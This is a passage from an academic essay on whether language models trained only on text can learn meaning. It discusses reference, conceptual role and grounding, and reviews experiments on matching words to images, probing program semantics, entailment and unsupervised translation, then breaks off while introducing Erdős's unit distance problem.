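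Premise 4 is also too narrow as a general definition of understanding. A pupil who misses the sarcasm in her teacher's "Well done" has still understood the sentence, though not what the teacher meant by it. Bender and Koller can make this distinction because they separate standing meanings from intents, but under premise 4 only grasping the intent is understanding. Most people would say that someone who grasps the standing meaning has understood something.

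Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, distinguish two senses in which a model might have intentions. In the first, a system speaks with intent if its words come from an internal representation of what they mean. They think language models do this, since the models' main function is to convert internal states into language. In the second, intent requires planning to achieve something with a sentence. They conjecture that large models probably plan in some implicit way, though less well than people do. Someone who thinks intention requires consciousness would still deny that the models have intentions, even if experiments found this planning.

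### Reference and the history of a word

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. This view, called externalism, contradicts the older and natural idea that a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs about it.

On Kripke's account of names, roughly, someone first attaches a name to a thing, other people learn the name from them, and each new user means to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A later use then refers to the thing at the start of the chain, whatever the later speaker believes about it. Someone who hears of Peano and gives his name to her cat starts a new chain.

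Putnam made a similar case for common nouns. He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the stuff in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the substances people had been using it for. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so because she defers to people who can tell the two trees apart.

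Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They start from Putnam's 1981 story of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant hasn't depicted Churchill, because it knows nothing of him and wasn't drawing anything. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, ants at a picnic form a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved it.

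Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that outputs the sentence is more like Luke or more like the ants. Sceptics argue that it is more like the ants, because it receives only form, and form doesn't determine what words refer to.

They answer that Luke differs from the ants because he got the word "Peano" from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, while the ants got it from nobody. His knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, since in their story everything he believes about Peano comes from one false sentence. If "Peano" in his message referred to whoever fits that belief, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But the message is false, so the word must refer to Peano.

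A model trained on the same sentence also got the word from that community. Its input is more than bare form because it consists of strings that people had already used to refer to things. A string's history can fix what it refers to even if the model has no access to that history, just as Luke's word refers to someone other than the discoverer of incompleteness, though Luke doesn't know this.

This moves the question from the model's experience to whether it belongs to a speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen consider two reasons to think it doesn't. First, members have to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They don't think this is much of an obstacle, because language models are best at connecting words with each other. Second, a speaker has to intend her word to refer. If this means intending it to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, Luke's case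 has already refuted the requirement. But it could also mean intending, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use the word as her community does. Children seem to have this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber, although he has never met any of them. The case shows that isolation from the world isn't enough to prevent reference. It is less useful for understanding models, because Izzy has a human brain and badly wants to leave, so nobody doubts that he has intentions.

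Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer, and they treat whether the model itself refers as a separate question. They also note that Bender and Koller's main claim is about whether a system can learn the relation between words and things, while theirs is about whether its words stand in that relation. This limits the force of their argument against premise 3, because words can stand in the relation without the thing that contains them having learned it, as the words in a printed encyclopaedia do.

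The account suits names better than some other words. The blind woman's "red" refers to red because she uses the word as sighted people do. "Prime number" is harder to explain, because numbers don't cause anything, so no chain of causes can begin with one. A defender could say that the chain begins with a definition, but then the definition fixes the reference and the chain only passes it on.

### An internalist reply, and a library

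Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied to Mandelkern and Linzen in 2024 with "an internalist rejoinder". Internalists about meaning hold that the important facts are in the speaker's mind, such as the concepts she connects with a word and the ways she can combine them. An internalist can accept Mandelkern and Linzen's account of "Peano" and still deny that we learn much about language from it, because names are unusual in having so little content besides their bearer. To use "although", "borrow" or "nearly", a speaker has to have grasped something herself, and belonging to a community is no substitute. On this view, Mandelkern and Linzen may be right about names while leaving out most of what people mean by "meaning".

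Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a comparison close to the encyclopaedia one, under the name "bibliotechnism". A library contains meaningful text without meaning anything itself. Its books have derivative meaning, which they get from the people who wrote them. Perhaps a language model is an unusual library that recombines its books but adds no meaning of its own.

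A new sentence made of old words can inherit its meaning from the words and the way they combine, so the obvious objection, that models write sentences that aren't in any book, isn't fatal. Mandelkern and Linzen say that Lederman and Mahowald don't count models as members of our speech communities but think the models' words refer anyway, because models are causally sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

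Newly coined names are harder to explain. Suppose a model writes, "Let Bertha be the smallest prime above 10¹⁰⁰. Bertha is odd." The second sentence is true and seems to be about a particular number (10¹⁰⁰ + 267). But nobody had used "Bertha" for that number before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. One solution is to accept that the model has attitudes, such as an intention to use "Bertha" for that number, which would make it more like a librarian than a library.

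A defender of the library view could answer that the old words "the smallest prime above 10¹⁰⁰" already pick out the number, so the name gets its reference from the description. This works quite well for Bertha, but it doesn't explain the word "let", because naming is an act that someone has to perform. If the user goes on to talk about Bertha, one could say that they have adopted the name. But if a program checks the text and nobody reads it, there is no such user. One then has to credit the model with some minimal intention, credit the developers with a very general one, or deny that "Bertha" refers at all.

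### Meaning as role

Piantadosi and Hill think the debate puts too much weight on reference. We understand "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be one. We can even reason that the king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, would presumably live in the Presidio. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both expressions without knowing this, so the two can't have meant the same thing to those people.

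Their best example is "postage stamp". Most of us picture a small piece of paper with a perforated edge. But a country could issue stamps made of glass, stamps that exist only online, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. We would recognise these as stamps without having considered them before, because we know what stamps are for. You pay for one and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards came along, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because a change in the concept of payment carries over to every concept connected with it.

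Conceptual role theory holds that the meaning of a word is the part it plays among a person's other concepts, including what she infers from it and to it. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate this with the physics equation f = m·a, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them separately. Most people who use the equation know little else about what force or mass ultimately is.

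If meaning consists in relations between internal states, we can't tell whether a model has meaning from how developers trained it. We have to examine how its states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach a network the right relations because human concepts produced the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, more important for "water" than for "justice". On this view, the octopus that can't recognise a coconut lacks that part but has others.

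Piantadosi and Hill criticise Bender and Koller for assuming that reference is the key to meaning. This isn't quite fair, because Bender and Koller define meaning by intent and allow intents about abstract things. But they do require every standing meaning to have an interpretation outside language, and Piantadosi and Hill give good reasons to doubt that this interpretation accounts for most of the meaning of many words.

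"Prime number" suits the role account best. Someone who knows that a prime is a whole number above 1 divisible only by 1 and itself, and can use this to reject 91 because it is 7 × 13, seems to understand the term fully. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, makes a similar point about axioms, whose meaning for most mathematicians lies in their role in a formal system. On the role account, the blind woman also knows much of what "red" means. She knows that red is nearer to orange than to green, that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and that an object can't be red and green all over. She lacks the part of the role that connects "red" with how things look, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't know what the word means.

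The student's use of "Peano" is a problem for the account. For him, the name has the role "person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is Gödel's role. If role determined reference, he would be talking about Gödel rather than Peano.

This is a small case of a much larger objection, that a network of concepts can be coherent without being connected to anything outside it. Stevan Harnad made the point in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, much like the reader in Bender's Thai library. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, add that there are indefinitely many coherent networks, and ask what picks out the one that fits our world. A reader of fantasy novels can learn as much about dragons as about otters, so both words can have rich roles in the reader's network of concepts even though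 only otters exist.

Defenders of roles can reply that only some words need their own connection to the world. Borchmann quotes the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who compared a language to mathematics in that we can define most words using others but have to take a few as self-evident, or the definitions would be circular. This reply is reasonable, but it partly concedes the objection, because those few words must get their meaning from something other than their role among words. Whether a large enough structure could fix its own connection to the world is a separate problem.

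Another objection concerns what kind of role counts. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports an argument by Sambrotta (2025) that language models follow statistical patterns, not norms of inference. A child who mistakenly calls 91 prime can see that she ought to take it back, whereas a model that merely becomes less likely to call 91 prime after correction may not be following a rule at all. The objection has some force if meaning something requires holding oneself to a rule. It has less if meaning depends only on which inferences a system actually makes, as Piantadosi and Hill seem to think.

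### Five kinds of grounding

Much of the argument about whether models lack "grounding" arises because people use the word differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses. The last column below gives a judgment about a model trained only to predict text.

| Kind | Connects a word or internal state with | In a text-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | the thing itself, such as a dog | disputed |
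| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements | no |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | yes |
| Communicative | an interpretation that speakers agree on | partly |
| Epistemic | a store of facts | yes, in its parameters |

"Partly" is the least certain entry. A model can ask a user what she means and adjust its answers, which is how people establish common ground. But if common ground requires each side to track the other's intentions, the entry depends on the unsettled question about intent. Coelho Mollo and Millière place Bender and Koller's definition of meaning under this kind.

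They then argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation with another. Linking the word "football" to a memory of kicking a ball doesn't explain what makes the memory about footballs. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does throughout her life. Developers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would have ample sensorimotor grounding. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of *other* people's contact with the world, so it wouldn't automatically have referential grounding.

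The published version of the argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is needed because representations can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, whereas a nerve cell whose function is to detect edges misrepresents the world when it fires and no edge is there.

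Text meets the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how we can all talk about enriched uranium, though hardly any of us has encountered it. For the second condition, they rely mainly on training with human ratings. When raters reward accurate answers, training preserves internal states that help the model produce them, so these states acquire the function of tracking facts. If the model later outputs a falsehood, it has misrepresented something, not just produced an unlikely string.

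One weakness of this last argument is that raters reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If most of them share a mistake, training will favour it, and one could say that the function is to track raters' opinions. The same worry applies to people, who also learn many words from teachers with false beliefs, but people have other ways of finding out what is true. Wojciech Kryszak raises another difficulty in a comment on a blog post about Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper (both are titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*). He asks how language models differ from simple industrial controllers, which engineers also tune until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A defender might accept that a controller represents temperature in a very modest way. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they don't claim that a system with referential grounding understands anything.

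In the same post, they suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without ratings. This is most plausible for something like a board game, where tracking the position helps a model predict the next legal move. They also warn that a model's representations might not match human concepts at all. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

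### Inheriting or circumventing

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argued in December 2025 that models don't solve the grounding problem but circumvent it, by exploiting content that humans have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(h) contains the claims that an ideally capable reader could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(h) contains the claims that a reader draws from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

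P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that everything in it is also something the sources support. A claim that fails this test is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. For example, if the sources say only that a bridge opened in 1932, a model that adds a correct guess about the engineer's birthday has hallucinated.

Their diagram also has an arrow from people to the world, for direct experience, and no such arrow for the model. But P_human describes a person consulting texts, so it doesn't use that arrow. The formula therefore compares two ways of using text and can't show which has meaning. A conclusion about meaning depends on the further claim that solving the problem requires direct access to the world.

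Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's words refer to things only by way of people, but they disagree about whether this makes the meaning any less the model's own. The name "Peano" shows why this is hard to settle. Luke also relies entirely on other people's contact with Peano, and nobody says that he has circumvented anything. Unlike a model, though, Luke has met plenty of other things, including people, so he relies on others in this way for only some of his words, while the model does so for all of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a substantial difference from the biological case. It would settle the question if every speaker needed some first-hand contact with things in order to mean anything, but Izzy's case is a reason to doubt that.

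### The 2020 conclusion on each account

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form doesn't learn meaning. This is true by definition if to mean something is to intend it and a system that only predicts strings can't intend anything. But the second condition needs its own argument, and it concerns models as speakers. Whether a model can learn to recover other people's intents, as premise 4 requires, remains an empirical question.

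On the reference account, the conclusion is false if models can belong to a speech community and if learning a word's meaning only requires coming to use it with its usual reference. The conclusion can be true of words like "coconut" if the learner must also be able to pick out the thing. But by that standard, many competent English speakers haven't learned the meaning of "elm", because they can't pick out an elm.

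Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions give a mixed result. Their main argument relies on human ratings, so it applies to chatbots that the 2020 paper exempts. It does not refute the paper's conclusion about pure text predictors, except perhaps in areas like board games.

The conclusion that meaning cannot be learned from text alone is weakest on the role account. It is false as a general claim if text can supply the whole role of "prime number" and much of the role of "red", though it still holds for the part of "red" that depends on seeing. How much of a word's role a network acquires from text depends on what the text contains and what the network does with it.

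## What can be learned from text alone

Premise 3, that form carries too little signal for learning meaning, is a claim about learning, so researchers can study it with proofs and experiments. Bender and Koller write that their octopus, if shown several objects, couldn't pick out the one a word refers to. Whether that is true depends on how closely the patterns among words match the patterns among things.

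### Four words and four pictures

Suppose a learner has worked out from English text how closely four words are related to each other, with larger numbers for less related pairs.

| | cat | dog | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| **dog** | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| **car** | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **lorry** | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

It has also measured how different four pictures look from each other. It has never seen a word next to a picture.

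| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| **2** | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **3** | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| **4** | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

There are 24 ways to pair the words with the pictures. The smallest distance, 2, is between "car" and "lorry" in one table and between pictures 1 and 3 in the other. The largest, 9, is between "cat" and "lorry", and between pictures 1 and 2. "Lorry" is the only word in both pairs and picture 1 is the only picture in both, so picture 1 is the lorry. Picture 3 must then be the car and picture 2 the cat, which leaves picture 4 for the dog. This is the only pairing that makes all six distances agree. The closest wrong pairing swaps the car and the lorry, and gets four of the six distances wrong by 1 each. With real measurements the tables never agree exactly, so a program has to look for the pairing that disagrees least, and small errors could easily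 lead it to that swap.

Suppose instead that the distances are symmetrical. In both tables, the cat and the dog are 2 apart, the car and the lorry are 2 apart, and each animal is 8 from each vehicle. Eight pairings of words with pictures then fit perfectly, because either pair of words can go with either pair of pictures, and each pair can go either way round. In four of the eight, both animals get vehicle names. In the terms Michael used for his dice, the learner is missing three bits. If someone points at picture 1 and says "lorry", the learner gains two of them, since picture 3 must then be the car and only which animal is which remains unknown.

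### Newman and Putnam on structure

In both versions, the learner could at least measure how the pictures differed. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman considered what happens without such a measurement. Bertrand Russell had argued that we learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts or the relations are. Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing, because the claim that *some* relation among the things has a certain pattern is bound to be true as long as there are enough things.

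For example, you could pair the four pictures with the words at random, so that "cat" goes with the picture of the lorry. If you then define the "distance" between two pictures as the number in the word table for their assigned words, the two tables agree perfectly. This works for any of the 24 possible pairings. The made-up distance has nothing to do with how the pictures look, but someone who knows only the pattern has no grounds for rejecting it.

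Putnam made a related argument about language in 1981. Suppose you mentally swap a cat called Tom with Big Ben. Let "Tom" refer to Big Ben, and let "is asleep" apply to a thing if whatever it has been swapped with is asleep. "Tom is asleep" is then true in exactly the same situations as before, although it is now about a clock tower. You can reinterpret all the other words in the same way, for any swap, without changing whether any sentence is true. So even a complete list of true sentences wouldn't show which things the words refer to.

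This is good support for one version of premise 3, that a learner that has only the pattern of the text can't tell from it what the words refer to. But the argument applies equally to people. Everything you believe about Tom could also be about Big Ben if the rest of your words were reinterpreted to match. Since nobody concludes that you have no idea what "Tom" refers to, something other than the pattern must settle what the name refers to. One candidate is causal contact with the cat, your own or that of the people you got the name from. Putnam replied that a theory of causal contact is only more sentences, which can be reinterpreted too. His critics answered that the contact itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone has a theory of it.

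The philosopher David Lewis offered another candidate. He thought that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, and that our words refer to the natural groups unless we do something to prevent it. On his view, "looks like" is a better relation than the made-up distance. This matters for a learner that has photographs as well as text, because a network that compares photographs by their appearance can't use made-up distances. Only the milder problem of symmetry remains, and its seriousness depends on what real words and photographs are like.

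### Matching real words and photographs

In the thought experiment about jumping dogs, the learner had text and photographs but no link between them. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to recover the link from distances alone, using networks that others had already trained. A vision network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, and a language network does the same with a piece of text, so the distance between two photographs or two texts is easy to compute. In 2024 Huh and colleagues had proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that these distances become more alike as networks and their training data grow, whichever medium the networks learn from.

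For each of ten classes of object, such as cats and ships, Schnaus and colleagues averaged the numbers for many photographs, and separately the numbers for several phrases naming the class. A program then compared all 3,628,800 ways to pair the photograph averages with the phrase averages and picked the one with the least disagreement. Guessing gets 10% of the classes right on average, and most of the networks did better. The best were from the DINOv2 family, which learns from photographs without any text. They got 80% right on one collection of photographs and 100% on another.

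So distances within each medium can be enough to match words to kinds of things, at least for ten familiar kinds. But the researchers helped the program considerably by using human labels to sort the photographs into classes before averaging them, and by choosing the same ten classes for both media. The language networks were also probably not "pure" in Bender and Koller's sense, since developers usually train networks of this type further on pairs of sentences with related meanings.

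Schnaus and colleagues also ran a harder test without the labels. A program sorted the photographs into clusters by appearance and matched the clusters to ten words. The best combination of networks gave 51.1% of the photographs the right word. The figure fell to 37.3% when the same vision network was paired with a different language network. This test is much closer to the thought experiment, although someone still had to supply a list of words known to fit.

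Matching gets less accurate with more classes. For two collections of 100 classes each, the researchers picked the subsets whose distances agreed best, which they could do only because they knew the right answers. Accuracy still fell as the subsets grew, and the good results were mostly for fewer than 40 classes. A nearly optimal pairing can also get most classes wrong. On one ten-class problem, the best pairing was entirely correct, but two standard shortcut methods, which usually find a good pairing rather than the best one, got only 34% and 38% of the classes right.

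Some details of the experiment also count against a strong reading of the platonic hypothesis. A vision network's training method made more difference than its size. The best network for most of the larger problems was CLIP, which had learned from images with captions, so captions seem to bring the two sets of distances closer together. Schnaus and colleagues also point out that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, can't be photographed, and that symmetry can leave several pairings equally good. They don't claim that existing networks can be matched for arbitrary concepts.

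None of this enables a system to count the jumping dogs in a particular photograph, which requires finding the dogs and understanding "jumping" and "how many". But these results are hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's claim that the form of English contains no information about which outside things a speaker might be referring to. The text evidently contained enough information to pair "cat" with photographs of cats once a network had some photographs to compare. If the octopus in their story could see the islands clearly, it might therefore need less help learning what words refer to than the story suggests.

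### What assertions can teach about programs

The Java thought experiment left open how much a model could learn about programs from the assertions in unit tests. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical result on this. The paper assumes that programmers mostly write true assertions, so a huge amount of code would reveal which expressions are equal. It then gives the learner more information than any real text could, by letting it query whether two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program and always returning the right answer.

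If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed. To represent "2+2", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asking whether each has the same value as "2+2", and stops at the first that does. It then represents "2+2" by that string's position in the list. Every other expression with the same value gets the same position, so the learner can always tell which expressions are equal. It has learned structure in Newman's sense. It knows that "2+2" and "4" belong together, which is enough to pass this test.

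The learner can fail if the value of an expression depends on where it appears. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that each contain a secret number M. The programs in a language check whether various numbers are smaller than M. Suppose the learner asks about 5, 80 and 1,000, and every check comes out true. M could be 1,001, or it could be infinite, in which case the check always comes out true. As long as every check comes out true, no finite number of questions lets the learner tell whether M is finite, so it can't be sure of getting every program right.

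They take this to strengthen Bender and Koller's position on code, though they say they haven't proved anything about natural languages. The proof depends on the very strict requirement that the learner never make a mistake, for numbers of any size. They mention in a footnote that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Without a limit, a person who hadn't been told M would be stuck too. The result rules out a general guarantee that assertions are enough, but a learner could fall short of that guarantee and still know what almost every program does.

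*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) examines what an actual network learns. Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. The five commands in their version move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. In the training text, each program followed five examples, each showing a starting grid and the grid the program would produce from it.

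The text therefore contained inputs and outputs, which the Java thought experiment excluded, so this experiment doesn't test that case. But it does test Bender and Koller's claim that a learner needs special equipment from its developer to use unit tests, because Jin and Rinard trained a model of standard design only to predict the next token.

They then showed the network 10,000 new sets of examples and had it write a program for each. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs produced the right grid in all five examples. Only about 10% did halfway through, and most of the improvement came in the last quarter of training.

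The examples show where the robot starts and finishes, but not where it is in between. Jin and Rinard tested whether the network kept track of this as it wrote each command. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to use the network's internal activity to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. The best type of probe scored 82.3% on these three combined.

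A powerful enough probe could have learned to work out the robot's position itself, even if the network stored only a list of the commands so far. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" meant "move forward", for example. They then trained new probes to track the robot under the new meanings, using the same internal activity as before. If the network stored only a list, the new probes should have done just as well. Instead, the best type of probe scored 76.1%, down from 82.3%, and a simpler type scored 66.7%, down from 79.1%.

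The fall from 82.3% to 76.1% is better evidence than the 82.3% itself. A probe that scores 76.1% on meanings the network never encountered must be computing much of the answer itself, so we can credit the network with only part of the original score. Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents what it is about to write, but this is less convincing. Guessing that the next command won't change the robot's current state is right 83.9% of the time, while the best probe for the next state was right only 79.2% of the time. For the state two commands ahead, the probe beat the same kind of guess by less than two percentage points.

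Even on a cautious reading, the experiment counts against the idea that a developer has to build in the ability to use examples. But the conditions were favourable. Five correct examples preceded every program, whereas most code on GitHub has no such examples next to it. The inputs and outputs were strings, so the network never had to connect a word with a physical object.

### Which sentences follow from which

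One sentence entails another if the second has to be true whenever the first is. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the reverse. On the view that meaning is role, a large part of knowing what a sentence means is knowing what it entails. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, set out to prove that entailments can be recovered from text, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote it.

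They begin with very simple speakers, who choose at random among the sentences they believe and may stop at any point. For example, a third of speakers might think John has no cats, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two. The available sentences are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A speaker who thinks John has two cats can say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats", or stop. A speaker who thinks John has one cat can only say "John has a cat" or stop.

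| Text begins | Probability |
|---|---|
| "two cats", then "two cats" | 3.7% |
| "two cats", then "a cat" | 3.7% |
| "a cat", then "a cat" | 12.0% |
| "a cat", then "two cats" | 3.7% |

Anyone who says "two cats" also believes "a cat", so they are just as likely to say that next as to repeat themselves. But many people who say "a cat" don't believe "two cats", so the last two probabilities differ. In general, if p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, x entails y exactly when

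p(xy) = p(xx)

A model that knew these probabilities could tell which sentence entails which without ever having met John or a cat.

Real people don't talk like this, so Merrill and colleagues also consider speakers who try to be informative and brief, following principles that Grice proposed for conversation. Such a speaker never says anything she believes is false, and avoids telling her listener what he already knows. The test then becomes

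p(xy) ÷ p(x and stop) = p(yy) ÷ p(y and stop)

If x entails y, adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice, so the two sides are equal. (In an erratum, they later added that the two sides can also be equal, or nearly so, when y almost contradicts x.)

The proof also assumes an ideal model that knows the exact probability of every text. Counting sentences in a real collection would be a poor substitute. For sentences of four words, Merrill and colleagues estimate that you would need about ten billion sentences, roughly as many as in GPT-3's training data, and for ten words about ten million times more. A neural network can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but they doubted that this would help much. The test uses the probability of someone saying the same thing twice in a row, and such repetition is so rare that training puts little pressure on the network to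 estimate that probability accurately.

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailed or not. On the general collections, the difference between the two sides of the equation separated the two groups better than chance, and the separation was generally clearer for better models. But the effect was the reverse of what the theory predicts. According to the theory, people should avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, yet the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than others.

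To find out why, the researchers looked for entailed sentences in books, news, reviews and other texts. Depending on the source, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. The theory's ideal speaker would produce one less than once in 100,000 sentences. About 44% of the examples repeated something, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained about the lemon in his beer, then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Merrill and colleagues suspect the main cause is explanation, since people often give their reasons and then state what follows from them. They couldn't say why pairs of sentences whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" behaved as the original theory predicts, and they acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities might have caused the reversal.

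The test may work simply because a sentence entailed by another tends to share its topic and some of its words, which by itself makes it more likely to come next. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with what sentence length alone would predict, but that doesn't rule out an effect of shared words. Such an effect is plausible, because Bender and Koller had already cited a study in which BERT judged entailment largely by overlapping words and did worse than chance on examples chosen so that this wouldn't work.

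The reversal also shows how much depends on the assumptions about speakers. The models' probabilities did contain information about entailment, but anyone relying on the 2022 theory would have read most of it backwards. The researchers learned the right direction from the human labels. The direction is only one bit of information, and a network may not need it to predict well, but we need it to tell from the probabilities whether one sentence entails another.

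Even a perfect account of which sentences entail which would not settle what their words refer to. Putnam's swaps change what words refer to without changing the truth of any sentence in any situation, so they don't change what any sentence entails. The proof is therefore a problem for Bender and Koller if meaning is mostly a matter of role in inference, but much less of one if a word's meaning has to include what it refers to.

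### Translation without translated examples

Bender and Koller themselves named a possible counterexample, a system that learns from unconnected texts in two languages and translates as accurately as an ordinary one. Its problem is much the same as that of the learner with the four pictures, except that it must match words to words rather than words to pictures. The word for "cat" is near the word for "dog" in both French and English, so a program can look for the pairing that makes the distances agree. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this in 2018 with the same measure of disagreement that Schnaus and colleagues later used for photographs. Once a system has a rough dictionary, it can learn to translate whole sentences by translating them into the other language and learning to recover the originals.

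These systems, which learn without translated examples, improved quickly. In 2019 Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre reported one that translated from English to German slightly better than the winner of a 2014 competition, which had learned from translated examples. But systems that learn from such examples had improved a great deal since 2014. In 2020 Kim, Graça and Ney compared the two approaches on ten translation tasks, and systems given only 50,000 translated sentence pairs did better on all ten. The systems without translated examples did especially badly when the two languages were very different. On that evidence, the condition had not been met by 2020.

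Today's chatbots translate very well, but they aren't the test Bender and Koller had in mind, because their training text contains many translations. In 2023 Briakou, Cherry and Foster found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model. These pairs are still form, so a chatbot's success shows that a system can learn to translate from strings alone, but not that it can do so from two unconnected collections of text.

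Bender and Koller's fallback claim, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, is plausible as far as reference goes. A system could learn that a Thai word and a Korean word have the same position in their languages without learning what either refers to, just as the learner in the arithmetic proof knew that two expressions were equal. In Bender and Koller's notation, the system would have learned that two forms share a standing meaning, but not what that meaning is.

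The fallback is harder to accept for everything else that goes into a good translation. In a French translation of "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" has to be masculine if it refers to the trophy and feminine if it refers to the suitcase, so a translator has to work out which of them is too big. If "big" is changed to "small", the pronoun changes too. A system that reliably got such sentences right would have to use information about how objects fit inside each other, or at least a pattern in text that serves the same purpose. Bender and Koller can still say that the system doesn't understand the sentence, because it couldn't recognise a suitcase. But then it mainly lacks the ability to connect words with things, and their conclusion becomes easier to defend mostly because it rules out much less.

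## What performance and internal structure show

Teachers judge whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems, and sometimes by asking how the pupil got the answers. Researchers can set problems for a language model too, but unlike teachers, they can also read the numbers inside the network while it works and change them to see what happens.

Bender and Koller predicted that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose a system trained only on form, and they tried the hardest case from their octopus thought experiment on GPT-2. They wrote that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks, then asked what to do. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt that spelled out the task produced nothing more helpful.

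Current chatbots answer the same question sensibly, but this is now weak evidence because the paper has been online since 2020, along with other people's discussions of the bear. A better test would use a question whose answer nobody has written down.

### The unit distance problem

Open problems in mathematics meet this condition. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane. A large square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

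You can do better by rescaling the grid. In a grid with unit spacing, each point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, such as the one five steps to the right and the one three steps right and four up. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 are one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs. Other distances give even more, but the gain grows very slowly. The best grids have about

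n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, the fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement, so that the exponent always falls back towards 1.

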